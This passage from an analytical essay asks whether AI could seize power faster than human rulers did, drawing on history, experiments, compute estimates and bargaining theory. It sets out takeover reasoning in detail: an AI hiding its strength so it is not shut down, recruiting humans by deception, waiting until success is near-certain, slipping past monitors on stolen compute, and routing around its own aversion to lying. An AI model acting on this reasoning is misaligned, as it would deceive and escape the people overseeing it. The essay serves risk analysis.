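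Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power as those with fewer under most goals, meaning most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state and stay there forever, or enter a region of nine states and settle in whichever has the highest reward. If we assign ten different rewards to these ten states at random, the shutdown state will get the highest reward only one time in ten. A patient agent will therefore usually avoid shutdown.

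Thorstad replies with a case he calls Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most agents would go in. If they would, designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would realise that the Dreamland states are all much the same, counting states is not a good guide to what agents do.

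He also objects that a real agent acts on the goals it has, so we can learn little about its behaviour from a fact about shuffled versions of those goals. Carlsmith makes a similar point, using a comparison he credits to Ben Garfinkel, another writer on AI risk. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but that is no reason to think a particular car won't start. Engineers choose the arrangement, and AI developers at least try to choose the goals. Human goals aren't a random sample either, so to learn how much power people want, we have to look at what they do when power is easy to get.

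### Experiments on paying for control

Economists have measured the desire for control by putting a price on it. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, ran a card game with 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. In each round of the main experiment, a "principal" and an "agent" faced 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40, and 33 paid nothing. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose a card that round or give it to the agent. Each player could then buy a chance of learning where all the cards were, with a better chance costing more.

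Fehr and colleagues varied how much the principal would earn from the agent's favourite card. When it paid the principal only 20 points, the principal could expect to earn more by keeping control, and principals kept it about 85% of the time. When it paid 35 points, the principal could expect to earn more by giving up control, because the agent would then search harder and the principal could spend less on searching. A principal who cared only about money would have given up control every time, but in two versions of the game with this payoff, principals gave it up in 35.5% and 42.7% of cases. Those who gave it up earned 30% more in one version and 45% more in the other.

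Few principals can have believed that keeping control was more profitable. Fehr and colleagues asked them how hard they expected the agents to search, then calculated what they would have earned by giving up control and responding sensibly. By their own estimates, principals who kept control would have been better off giving it up in 68% of cases in the first version and 92% in the second. Practice helped somewhat. In a longer, 50-round game with larger rewards for giving up control, principals gave it up 56.5% of the time in the second half.

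Being overruled seems to have bothered people a lot. An agent with control could ignore a principal who had found her own best card. She then earned the same from the agent's card as if she had found nothing. But principals who had been overruled were 32 to 41 percentage points less likely to give up control in the next round, depending on the statistical model. Fehr and colleagues explain the reluctance to give up control mainly by a dislike of being overruled, and suggest that people did not want to regret handing over the choice.

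People might also keep control because they dislike the gamble of giving it up. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to rule this out. Principals stated the lowest effort from an agent at which they would hand over a decision. At that threshold, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive. The same principals then valued the two gambles behind that choice, with the same payoffs and odds but no decision right attached. On average, they valued the gamble that came with giving up control about 17% more highly, which means they had in effect been giving up that difference to keep the right to decide.

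These results count against the simplest preference explanation, that ordinary people don't care much about control. They fit better with a narrower one, that people may want to keep the control they have without wanting to extend it. The principals started with control and paid to keep it, but they had no chance to buy authority over more people.

In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira reports experiments in France and Japan that separated three motives for wanting control: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries placed a significant value on control for its own sake, but self-reliance was the only significant motive behind it. People who mainly want to rely on themselves have little reason to rule others. However, the experiments used a card game with small stakes, so they are weak evidence about what motivates people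 who command armies.

### Rulers with nobody to stop them

History offers rougher tests with much higher stakes. King Leopold II of Belgium is an unusually good case because he ruled two countries at the same time, with different limits on his power. In Belgium he had to share power with an elected parliament. From 1885 he was also the absolute ruler of the Congo Free State, where no legislature could restrain him. His officials forced villagers to gather rubber, and took hostages, mutilated people and killed them when deliveries fell short. Many historians think the population fell by millions before the Belgian state took over the colony in 1908.

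The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has argued that Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo differently because their institutions differed, since his character was the same. The comparison is imperfect because Leopold never visited the Congo, and racism made it easier for him and the Belgian public to ignore what happened there. But someone who had seen only his reign in Belgium, where he looked like a moderate constitutional monarch, would have badly underestimated how much power he would take if he could.

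Other leaders gave up power when they might have kept it. The Roman general Sulla won a civil war and became dictator in 82 BC, with no limit on his term. He had many of his opponents killed, rewrote the constitution, then resigned within about three years and retired to the country. In March 1783, George Washington talked officers of the unpaid American army he commanded out of defying Congress, and in December he resigned his commission. Washington might not have been able to hold on to power by force, but Sulla probably could have.

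Individual cases like these show that both kinds of ruler exist, but not how common each is. In 2020, Mila Versteeg and colleagues looked more systematically at presidents who had reached their term limits since 2000. About a third of them tried to stay on. The other two-thirds left, but many of them led countries where courts, parties or voters would probably have stopped them from staying. As with the mayor, it is hard to tell whether these presidents wanted no more power or just couldn't get it.

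Presidents and generals are also not typical people. Most of them competed for decades to get their jobs, and those with little appetite for power tended to drop out early. Most people may well find world domination unappealing, as Thorstad says, but the few who get close enough to attempt it are unusual. If only one adult in ten thousand would accept absolute power if it took little effort or risk, that would still be more than half a million people.

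This selection affects the two explanations differently. Lack of desire probably explains much of the restraint of people who never seek high office. It doesn't explain well why those who did seek it rose slowly, because most of them wanted more power and rivals, laws or old age held them back. The argument from history relies mostly on people who sought power and got it, such as founders, conquerors and party leaders. Constraint seems to explain most of their slowness, though Sulla and Washington show that it doesn't explain every case.

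### What this does to a forecast

A forecaster might give foom a 20% chance before considering human history. If people gained power slowly because they had to, she needs to decide how much that should change her number. To do so, she has to estimate how likely the slow human record would be if AI is going to foom, and how likely it would be if AI isn't.

The same facts about the world could affect both human history and the future of AI. For example, perhaps an agent with a small lead can usually use it to improve itself and pull further ahead of everyone else. If so, we might expect some person or state to have done this already, and an AI system to do it later. If no person or state has done it, that would be some evidence against foom.

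Suppose the forecaster thinks the slow record is 95% likely if there will be no foom and 50% likely if there will be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12

so her estimate falls from 20% to about 12%.

If she becomes convinced of the constraint explanation, she will think people would have gained power slowly whether or not AI is going to foom, because they couldn't redesign their own brains or copy themselves. The record is then equally likely either way, so her estimate stays at 20%. It stays there whether she puts both likelihoods at 95% or at 60%, because only their ratio affects the estimate.

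She may also be unsure which explanation is right. If she gives each a 50% chance, and assumes that which one is right doesn't depend on whether foom will happen, the likelihood of the slow record given foom is the average of 50% and 95%, or 72.5%. Her estimate is then about 16%.

The 50% figure is only an illustration and may be too low. If human careers are weak evidence about agents whose own abilities are rising steeply, the slow record should be only slightly less likely given foom than without it. With 80% instead of 50%, the estimate falls from 20% to about 17%, so even someone who rejects the constraint explanation may learn little about foom from human careers.

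If people gained power slowly only because they lacked the ability to go faster, their slowness is not evidence against foom, but it isn't evidence for it either. A forecaster who lowered her probability of foom from 20% to 12% because of human history should return to 20% if she accepts this explanation. To go higher, she would need evidence about AI itself, such as good reason to think that AI systems are free of the limits that slowed people down and can therefore improve themselves quickly.

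## Which limits on human power-seekers would also limit AI systems?

If constraints explain most of why human power-seekers rose slowly, a forecaster needs to know which constraints slowed them and whether AI systems face the same ones. Some came from the limits of the human body and mind, which software may escape. Others came from rivals, laws and the time it takes to build things, which AI systems would also face. It is less clear whether a few others would apply, because an AI system might use machines where a person would have needed other people.

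### One body and one working day

A person can be in only one place at a time, and opponents can exploit this. In the summer of 1813 the allies fighting Napoleon agreed on the Trachenberg Plan, under which their armies would retreat whenever Napoleon himself approached and attack the marshals he had left in charge elsewhere. Napoleon won at Dresden that August, but within about two weeks his subordinates lost at Grossbeeren, on the Katzbach, at Kulm and at Dennewitz. In October the allies combined their armies and beat him at Leipzig.

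AI systems don't have this problem. Anyone who holds the file that stores a trained AI model can run as many copies as their computers can handle:

number of copies = available computing capacity / capacity that one copy needs

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a well-known version of this calculation in 2022. He drew on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing power needed to train an AI system that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumed that one would appear around 2036 and calculated that its maker could use the computing power that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

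Round numbers, chosen here only for illustration, show how the sum works. If training takes 10^30 calculations and one copy needs 10^14 calculations a second, a copy uses about 3 × 10^21 in a year, and

10^30 / (3 × 10^21) ≈ 3 × 10^8

or about 300 million copies. Karnofsky put his own figure at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies had earned any money to rent more computers. He concluded that AI systems could defeat humanity by outnumbering people, even if they were no cleverer.

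The number of agents known to be running today is much smaller. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* *Counting AGIs* puts the number of human researchers behind recent AI progress between thousands and tens of thousands. But an agent isn't equivalent to a researcher, and Anthropic said that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area of research it measured. The 30,000 figure also doesn't refute Karnofsky's estimate, which was of how many copies of a future, more capable system could run.

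Estimates of how many workers' worth of AI could run today vary widely. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) counted the tokens (word fragments) that AI systems process in a day. They divided this by the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. The main text gives a figure of 7 million workers and the abstract gives "tens of millions", both only for a narrow set of tasks. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives 6.8 million for the whole world, assuming that each AI worker works 40 hours a week and writes about 100 tokens a second.

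Other assumptions give a far higher number. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that half an hour on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, produces about as much as an hour of expert work, on tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100s. If every AI chip in the world did nothing else, they would do about 40 million hours of work every hour. A full-time worker works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so that would match nearly 170 million full-time workers. The result depends heavily on how many tokens a given amount of useful work takes, which *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes as poorly measured.

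An AI system trying to gain power couldn't count on having this computing capacity, because the chips belong to companies that use them for other things. It would have to rent chips, use them without permission or persuade someone to provide them. So computing capacity limits AI systems, though much less than having one body limited Napoleon. People currently control most of that capacity.

### Slow learning and a short life

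Oliver Cromwell needed years to acquire his skill and reputation, and he couldn't pass them on. He was 43 and had no military experience when the English Civil War began in 1642. He became an outstanding cavalry commander, but he was 54 when he took office as Lord Protector, and he died less than five years later. His son Richard inherited the office without the army's respect and gave it up within nine months. The monarchy returned in 1660.

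Training a large AI model also takes time, usually months, but every copy starts with what the original learnt in training. The model doesn't age, and its developer can keep the file indefinitely. This limit on humans therefore mostly doesn't apply to AI systems.

That doesn't mean current AI systems could carry out a plan as long as Cromwell's career. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the upper end of what its tests could measure. Sixteen hours is two working days, and Cromwell took eleven years to go from cavalry captain to head of state, so the tests don't show whether a model could stick to a plan for that long.

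AI systems can also be short-lived, because developers often replace their models within months. Cromwell's death ended his rule before he could make it last, but an AI system that expected to be replaced soon might have a reason to act quickly. One reader of Barnett's outline argued that a misaligned AI system with a large advantage over humans might expect to lose that advantage soon, and would then have to use it before that happened.

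### Allies who may defect

Dictators need generals, ministers and police chiefs, any of whom may turn on them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), the political scientist Milan Svolik models how some dictators escape the threat of a coup by their allies. At first the dictator shares power with them. No court can enforce their bargain, so only the threat of a coup deters him from taking more than his share. He takes a little more anyway, perhaps by giving a regiment to a loyal friend. The allies can't clearly see what he is doing, and a failed coup could get them killed, so they may let it pass. They are then slightly weaker, which makes a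 coup less likely to succeed and his next step safer. After enough steps they can no longer threaten him. Svolik calls the dictator's position "contested" before that point and "established" after it.

Svolik argues that this path should be rare, because the dictator has to survive the early steps. If each of ten steps carried a 15% risk that his allies would overthrow him, his chance of surviving all ten would be 0.85^10, or about 20%. This only illustrates how small risks add up, since the model implies that the risk falls as he goes on. Joseph Stalin, who did survive, was one of several party leaders in the early 1920s, but by the end of the purges of the late 1930s he could have any Soviet official killed. He ruled until he died of a stroke in 1953.

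Stalin's slow start is weak evidence that he had modest ambitions, because a sudden grab for total power in 1923 would probably have united his colleagues against him.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, objects that dictators usually purge their rivals in full view of everyone. Saddam Hussein announced the names of officers he suspected and had them executed in front of their colleagues. Sudduth accepts that secrecy matters in some cases, but proposes another reason why allies might not resist. In her model, *p*₁ is their chance of carrying out a successful coup now, and *p*₂ is their chance later if the dictator leaves them alone. A purge of severity *c* takes time to work, and lowers their later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The allies will tolerate the purge if waiting is at least as good as striking now, so the harshest purge they will accept is

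*c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1

Suppose their chance is 20% now and would normally recover to 50%. The dictator can then make this temporary weakness last by setting *c* at 1.5, which keeps their later chance at 20%. Sudduth argues that a new dictator often gets this opportunity just after a coup, when few people are willing to attempt another, and she reports support for this in data on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 countries. A badly timed purge may lead to the leader's overthrow. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, whose supporters took over the key state buildings within 17 hours.

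An AI system that relied on people would have a similar problem. Karnofsky suggested that it might recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises, and have them rent servers and buy property for it. Any of these people could report it. This limit applies to AI systems for now, because they depend on people to run data centres and hold bank accounts.

Both models also suggest ways a developer might lose control gradually. In Svolik's model, a dictator gains power through steps too small or unclear to justify a coup, and an AI system might likewise gain authority through changes too small to justify an expensive shutdown. In Sudduth's model, people may also tolerate steps they can see clearly if they expect to be better able to respond later. For example, a company in a close race with a rival might keep using a worrying system because it expects to have better safety tools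 next year. The comparison is loose, because the company may be handing over authority by choice, but it suggests that monitoring alone would not be enough.

### Would copies of an AI act as one?

An AI system's copies might be allies that wouldn't defect. Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems would coordinate against people, so his estimate doesn't show whether they would.

Copies of one model have advantages over human conspirators. They start with the same training and may have the same goals. If those goals are about how the world should be, it might not matter which copy ends up in charge, whereas human generals usually care which of them does.

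Some evidence also suggests that copies can work together well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended AI safety problem. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. They closed 97% of the performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents had many more working hours than the two people, so the comparison overstates any advantage from teamwork. The agents also had a shared assignment and no obvious reason to compete, whereas conspirators usually quarrel over who gets what.

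Barnett doubts that AI systems would form a single bloc. Rival companies train different models, and even copies of one model may diverge when developers adapt them to different jobs. He also thinks that copies might have indexical preferences, which are preferences about oneself in particular. If two identical copies each want "more computing capacity for me", they want different things and may fight over the same chips.

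Barnett adds that coordination takes effort even when everyone agrees, which is partly why very large organisations waste so much effort. A commenter replied that engineers already merge AI models by combining their internal numbers. Barnett answered that he meant something harder, in which two agents become one that pursues a combination of their goals. He expects AI systems to get better at this gradually, and to be only modestly better than people at coordinating when they take over most decisions.

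Copies of an AI system would probably find it easier than people to share information and divide up work. Their loyalty to one another probably depends on whether their goals concern the world or themselves, and training could produce either. Identical copies may also be less secure as allies than they look. A human conspiracy can survive one member losing his nerve if the others don't, but if a developer found a way to get one copy to reveal a plan, the same method might well work on all the others.

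### Detection and coalitions of opponents

Someone who is stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all of them together. After Stalin's death, his security chief Lavrentiy Beria was arguably the most powerful man in Moscow. His colleagues arrested him in June 1953 and had him shot that December.

*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that fits this case. Four politicians have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and any group can eliminate the others if it has more power than they do. The three weaker politicians have a combined power of 12, so they can remove the strongest. Afterwards they are safe from one another, because none of them outweighs the other two, and if two eliminated the third, the stronger of the pair could then eliminate the weaker. None of the three would do better by siding with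 the strongest politician, because he could later eliminate any two of them.

But opponents don't always unite. Gehlbach and colleagues add a fifth politician, with power of 20, who stands for Stalin. Removing him would take all four of the others, and the one with power of 10 would refuse to help because he would be removed next. So the strongest politician stays in place because his rivals fear one another. An AI system might benefit in the same way if governments and companies worried more about their competitors than about the AI.

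Opponents also have to notice the threat. AI systems are in some ways much easier to watch than people, since a company can record everything its agents do, while a colonel can plot in private. Soni reports for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that Anthropic screens every action by agents on its internal platform before they carry it out. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and the screening blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total.

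A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and that about 50 cases reach a human. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed. A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient. The figures do show that agents inside one leading company work under constant observation, though an agent running on stolen or privately rented computers might not.

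People might also notice a problem and do nothing. Barnett expects AI coordination to improve slowly enough for us to see the harm and pull back. One of his readers replied that people saw the harms of climate change long ago and still haven't done much about them. Karnofsky thought there would probably be warning signs, but compared them with those before a civil war, when people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

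Speed would make a collective response harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the last century's events happening ten times faster, which would shrink the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the United States would have made a riskier decision if it had had only 24 hours. Human opponents limit AI systems today, but that limit would weaken if events moved faster than people can confer.

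### Factories, energy, permission and obedience

People who know how to do something may still lack the means to do it. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, but the United States didn't test the first atomic bomb until July 1945, after building enormous plants to produce the material for it. AI systems also need physical resources, including chips and electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, which has to wait for experiments.

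Getting legal permission also takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that an American committee met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. AI systems generally can't own property or sign contracts in their own right, so they need a person or company to do these things for them.

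People can get round the law, though. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Isabel Juniewicz estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Her report, summarised on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The smugglers had money and human contacts, which an AI system would first have to acquire.

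Laws and councils also need some force behind them. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that institutions restrain a dictator only when his allies can credibly threaten to rebel. This is a problem for Barnett's hope that AI systems will keep respecting human property under laws we wrote. If the argument carries over, those laws would protect people only as long as someone could enforce them against AI systems.

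Finally, a ruler needs people who will carry out orders. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu told his security forces to break up protests in Bucharest. As the protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Within three days soldiers had arrested him, and they executed him and his wife after a summary trial.

An AI system that wanted to rule by force today would need soldiers and police, as Ceaușescu did. This may be the external limit that AI could change most, since armed robots and drones might replace soldiers who refuse orders. Factories would have to build those machines first. In another report on Epoch AI's page, Denain and Rivière estimate future robot production from how long it takes to build factories and how many components suppliers can deliver.

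The table separates limits that come from human bodies and minds, which do not necessarily apply to AI systems, from limits in the surrounding world, which also apply to AI systems.

| Limit | Where it comes from | Does it bind AI systems in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| One body and one working day | Human bodies | No. Computing capacity sets the number of copies. |
| Slow learning and a short life | Human bodies and minds | Mostly not, though nobody has shown that models can follow a plan for years, and developers can retire them. |
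| Allies with interests of their own, where the allies are copies | Human minds, perhaps | Unclear. Copies cooperate well on shared tasks but might still have separate interests. |
| Human allies who may defect | The surrounding world | Yes, for as long as AI systems need people. |
| Detection and coalitions of opponents | The surrounding world | Yes, but less so where nobody is watching or events move too fast. |
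| Chips, factories and energy | The surrounding world | Yes. |
| Legal permission | The surrounding world | Yes, though people can break the law or act on an AI system's behalf. |
| People willing to obey | The surrounding world | Yes, until machines can replace them. |

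## When would an AI gain more by trading than by seizing power?

An AI system that didn't face most of the limits on human power-seekers might still leave governments alone if it expected to do better by obeying the law. Barnett thinks this is likely even for AI systems that could win a fight.

### Why a strong AI system might prefer to trade

Barnett starts from a standard model of rational choice, in which an agent compares the benefits and drawbacks of its options. A powerful AI could try to take over the world and seize everyone's property, or it could work, trade and invest under existing laws and become very rich. Even if a takeover would be easy, the AI would still have to compare what it would win with what it would earn by trading. Barnett imagines an AI that wants paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal. If it calculated that ruling the world would leave it with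 one paperclip fewer than trading would, it wouldn't attempt a takeover, however easily it could win.

Matthew Barnett expects an AI to gain more by trading than by fighting. Fighting uses up resources the AI could have spent on its goals, and the AI might lose. Beating weak opponents also gains it little, because they don't threaten its power. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects AI systems with goals of their own to campaign for legal personhood, then get jobs and sell their labour for property. Since specialisation makes trade profitable for both sides, he thinks even these systems may well leave humans better off.

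A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* defends the underlying model by pointing out that economists often assume people don't care about strangers' goals, and assume the same of firms and countries. Yet economists' models rarely predict that everyone will be at war.

Barnett's readers challenged his estimates of what an AI would gain and lose by going to war. One pointed out that an AI might be able to build Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors around a star. To such an AI, a war that destroyed most of what humans have built and set the AI back fifty years might seem a negligible loss. The same reader added that weak humans remain an indirect threat as long as they can build another AI with different goals.

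The Dyson sphere objection is only partly convincing. If a Dyson sphere is worth that much, everything humans own is tiny by comparison, and an AI could leave us the Earth and lose almost nothing. It would have a reason to fight only if people kept it from using the rest of the solar system, perhaps by refusing to let it build there. The point about rival AIs is harder to answer, because the prospect of rivals gives even a very rich AI a motive to control what people do.

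Another reader asked whether Barnett's model predicts what happened in Africa and the Americas. He replied that colonial wars were fought between societies with separate legal systems, whereas AI systems will grow up inside ours. He also said that colonising Africa probably wasn't very profitable for Europeans, which is awkward for his argument because they did it anyway. One explanation is that the people who decided on conquest weren't the ones who paid for it. Leopold II, for example, made a fortune from Congo rubber while other people bore the costs.

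### Carlsmith's framework

In the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes the same kind of choice in more detail. He asks when an AI system would "go rogue", meaning seek power in harmful ways that its developers didn't intend.

An AI can only weigh trading against seizing power if it makes plans, acts on them, sticks to them long enough to carry them out, and includes rogue plans among those it considers. It must also want some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it might not have time. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that roughly meet these conditions, because companies want AI that can run long projects, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build AI that plans over unlimited time.

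The AI then compares its best rogue option with its best option short of going rogue. Besides its chance of success, Carlsmith identifies four things that matter:

- **Satisfaction:** how much the AI likes its best option short of going rogue.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it dislikes trying and failing.

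His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to flee abroad and live under a false name, so the money will be worth less to her than it would be at home. She would also have to lie and steal. If she fails, she might face no consequences or go to prison. She has to weigh all this against her salary and how much she likes her job.

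An employer could keep an employee honest by paying her more or by making its computer system harder to hack, and her conscience may also help. Carlsmith calls changing what an AI wants "motivation control" and changing what it can do "option control". Societies use both against crime when they make theft difficult and teach children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk have paid too much attention to extreme versions of each, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power.

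The choice becomes much simpler if an AI can take over the world very easily and by many routes. Its aversion to failure hardly matters because success is nearly certain, and it can probably find a route that it doesn't mind taking. For example, an AI that refuses to lie could look for a plan that involves no lying, or one that doesn't count as lying by its own understanding of the word. Even a slight preference for ruling the world over its best alternative is then enough for it to take over. Bostrom gives an example of such a slight preference, in which an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one.

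The number of routes to power and their chances of success both matter. If an AI could easily seize power only by releasing a lethal virus, a firm aversion to killing people would be enough to stop it. Even with a hundred routes, if each had only a 60% chance of success, the AI would have to think hard about what would happen to it if it failed.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would be in this position after a fast takeoff, though somewhat weaker AI systems would probably be helping to guard it. (A later section discusses how large a lead this would require.) He notes that a group of AI systems could also be in this position if they could coordinate easily or if each could break away without the others' help.

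Barnett didn't think an earlier version of this framework answered him, because a takeover can be easy and still not worth doing. In Carlsmith's terms, he is saying that an AI's satisfaction with the best peaceful option could be very high. Another reader of that version put the value of that option close to zero for an AI whose goals don't overlap with ours, and doubted that people could successfully commit to sharing the long-term future with an AI in return for its cooperation. They disagree largely about how much an AI could expect to get from trade.

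### A worked example

Suppose that complete control of the world is worth 1 to an AI. Fighting for it would destroy a fraction *w* of that value, and a failed attempt would leave the AI with 0. If it trades instead, it gets a share *s* for certain. With a chance *p* of success, seizing power pays on average if

*p*(1 − *w*) > *s*, or *p* > *s*/(1 − *w*)

If fighting wastes 5% and the AI can get 0.8 by trading, it gains more by seizing power only if its chance of success is above 0.8/0.95, or about 84%. The table shows how this threshold changes when fighting still wastes 5% but the other assumptions vary. All the numbers are invented.

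| Situation | Share from trade | Chance of success above which seizing power pays |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 84% |
| The AI expects to be replaced and its share to fall | 0.3 | 32% |
| The AI is risk-averse | 0.8 | 92% |
| The AI is risk-averse and expects its share to fall | 0.3 | 56% |
| Failure is worth −0.5 instead of 0 | 0.8 | 90% |
| The AI dislikes every route to power, at a cost of 0.15 | 0.8 | None is high enough |

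The risk-averse AI values each outcome at the square root of the wealth it brings, so each extra bit of wealth matters less to it than the last. A guaranteed 0.8 is worth about 0.89 to it, and victory about 0.97. Some AI systems might have goals like this, but one that wanted as many paperclips as possible would not.

In the last row, even an AI that was certain to succeed would only break even by seizing power. A moderate aversion to lying or violence can therefore deter an AI as much as a large risk of failure, provided that it can't find a way to seize power that involves neither.

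Waste matters most when the AI already has a large share. If fighting destroyed 20% instead of 5%, an AI with a share of 0.8 would never gain by fighting, but the threshold for an AI with a share of 0.3 would rise only from 32% to 38%.

The formula also captures Barnett's point about weak opponents. An AI that owned 97% of everything would lose by fighting even if it were certain to win, because the war would destroy 5% of everything and the AI could gain only the remaining 3%. But if a thousand AI systems split that 97%, with about 0.1% each, any one of them would gain from attempting a takeover even if its chance of success were very small. Barnett would reply that its chance really would be very small, because it would have to defeat the other 999 as well.

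### Why bargains fail

The AI's share need not stay at 0.8. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to it, so people would do well to offer it more. If people keep whatever survives when the AI loses, fighting is worth only 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 to them, so both sides would prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.855 and 0.905 to fighting.

This is the central idea of *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon showed that under very broad conditions, rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to a destructive fight. He then found essentially two mechanisms that explain why states fight anyway.

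One reason two sides may fight instead of making a deal is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to misrepresent. This could be a serious problem with AI. An AI with a 90% chance of winning might hide its strength because people might otherwise shut it down. If people thought its chance was 30%, they might offer it a third of what is at stake, and it would do much better by attacking.

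The other mechanism is that the two sides can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state that would like to promise not to exploit a declining one later. The declining state would like to accept, but both know that nothing will hold the rising state to its promise once it is dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can.

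Fearon also considered goods that the two sides can't divide, such as a throne, but found this explanation for war less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are commitment problems too. Control of the world may seem indivisible, but the two sides could still avoid the damage of fighting by drawing lots for it, if each trusted the other to accept the result.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (not the Powell who counts coups) also explains why the speed of the change matters. To keep the peace, the weaker side must promise the temporarily stronger one at least as much over time as it could lock in by fighting now. Once the balance shifts, the side that made the promise may want to break it. If the shift is large and rapid enough, that side is certain to want to, and the stronger side, foreseeing this, fights first.

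A two-year version shows the arithmetic. Suppose that control is worth 1 in each year, and that the AI has a 90% chance of winning a fight this year but only a 20% chance next year. Attacking now is worth

0.9 × 0.95 × 2 = 1.71

If the AI waits, people could give it everything this year, which is worth 1. Next year they would need to give it only what it could win by fighting then, which is worth 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. Waiting is worth at most 1.19, so the AI attacks, even though both sides would prefer an enforceable promise. If its chance of winning fell only to 80%, waiting could be worth 1 + 0.76 = 1.76, and people could offer it enough to prevent an attack.

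Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare". If they are right, there are few economic cases that show how states behave when they expect one. Rapid progress in AI could make such shifts much more common, so the usual success of trade and diplomacy may be a poor guide to the future.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 came fairly close to a test. American officials knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own bomb, and they didn't attack. In April 1950, with the monopoly gone but the American lead still large, the planning paper NSC-68 advised President Truman against a preventive war. It said that atomic bombing alone was unlikely to make the Soviet government surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In Carlsmith's terms, the United States had a doubtful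 chance of success and a strong inhibition. So a country with a temporary lead doesn't always attack, though in this case it couldn't expect an easy victory.

People could also be in the position of the declining state. An AI system that is growing stronger can't easily prove that it will still respect human property when nobody can make it do so. That gives people a reason to restrict it early, and gives the AI a reason to fear that they will. If an AI with a growing lead can avoid being shut down, it should usually wait, because attacking with a 50% chance of success makes little sense if the chance will be 95% next year. While it waits, it would behave just like an AI that was willing to trade forever.

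### A lead that won't last

Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Barnett that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, might have to use its advantage before losing it. Finnveden noted that people hold most of the world's wealth and power today. If they learnt to build AI that reliably shared their goals, misaligned AI systems would have no competitive advantage over people who had such AI working for them. Powerful AI would probably speed up research on how to build AI that shares people's goals, so a misaligned AI that got far ahead of people might expect its lead to be short.

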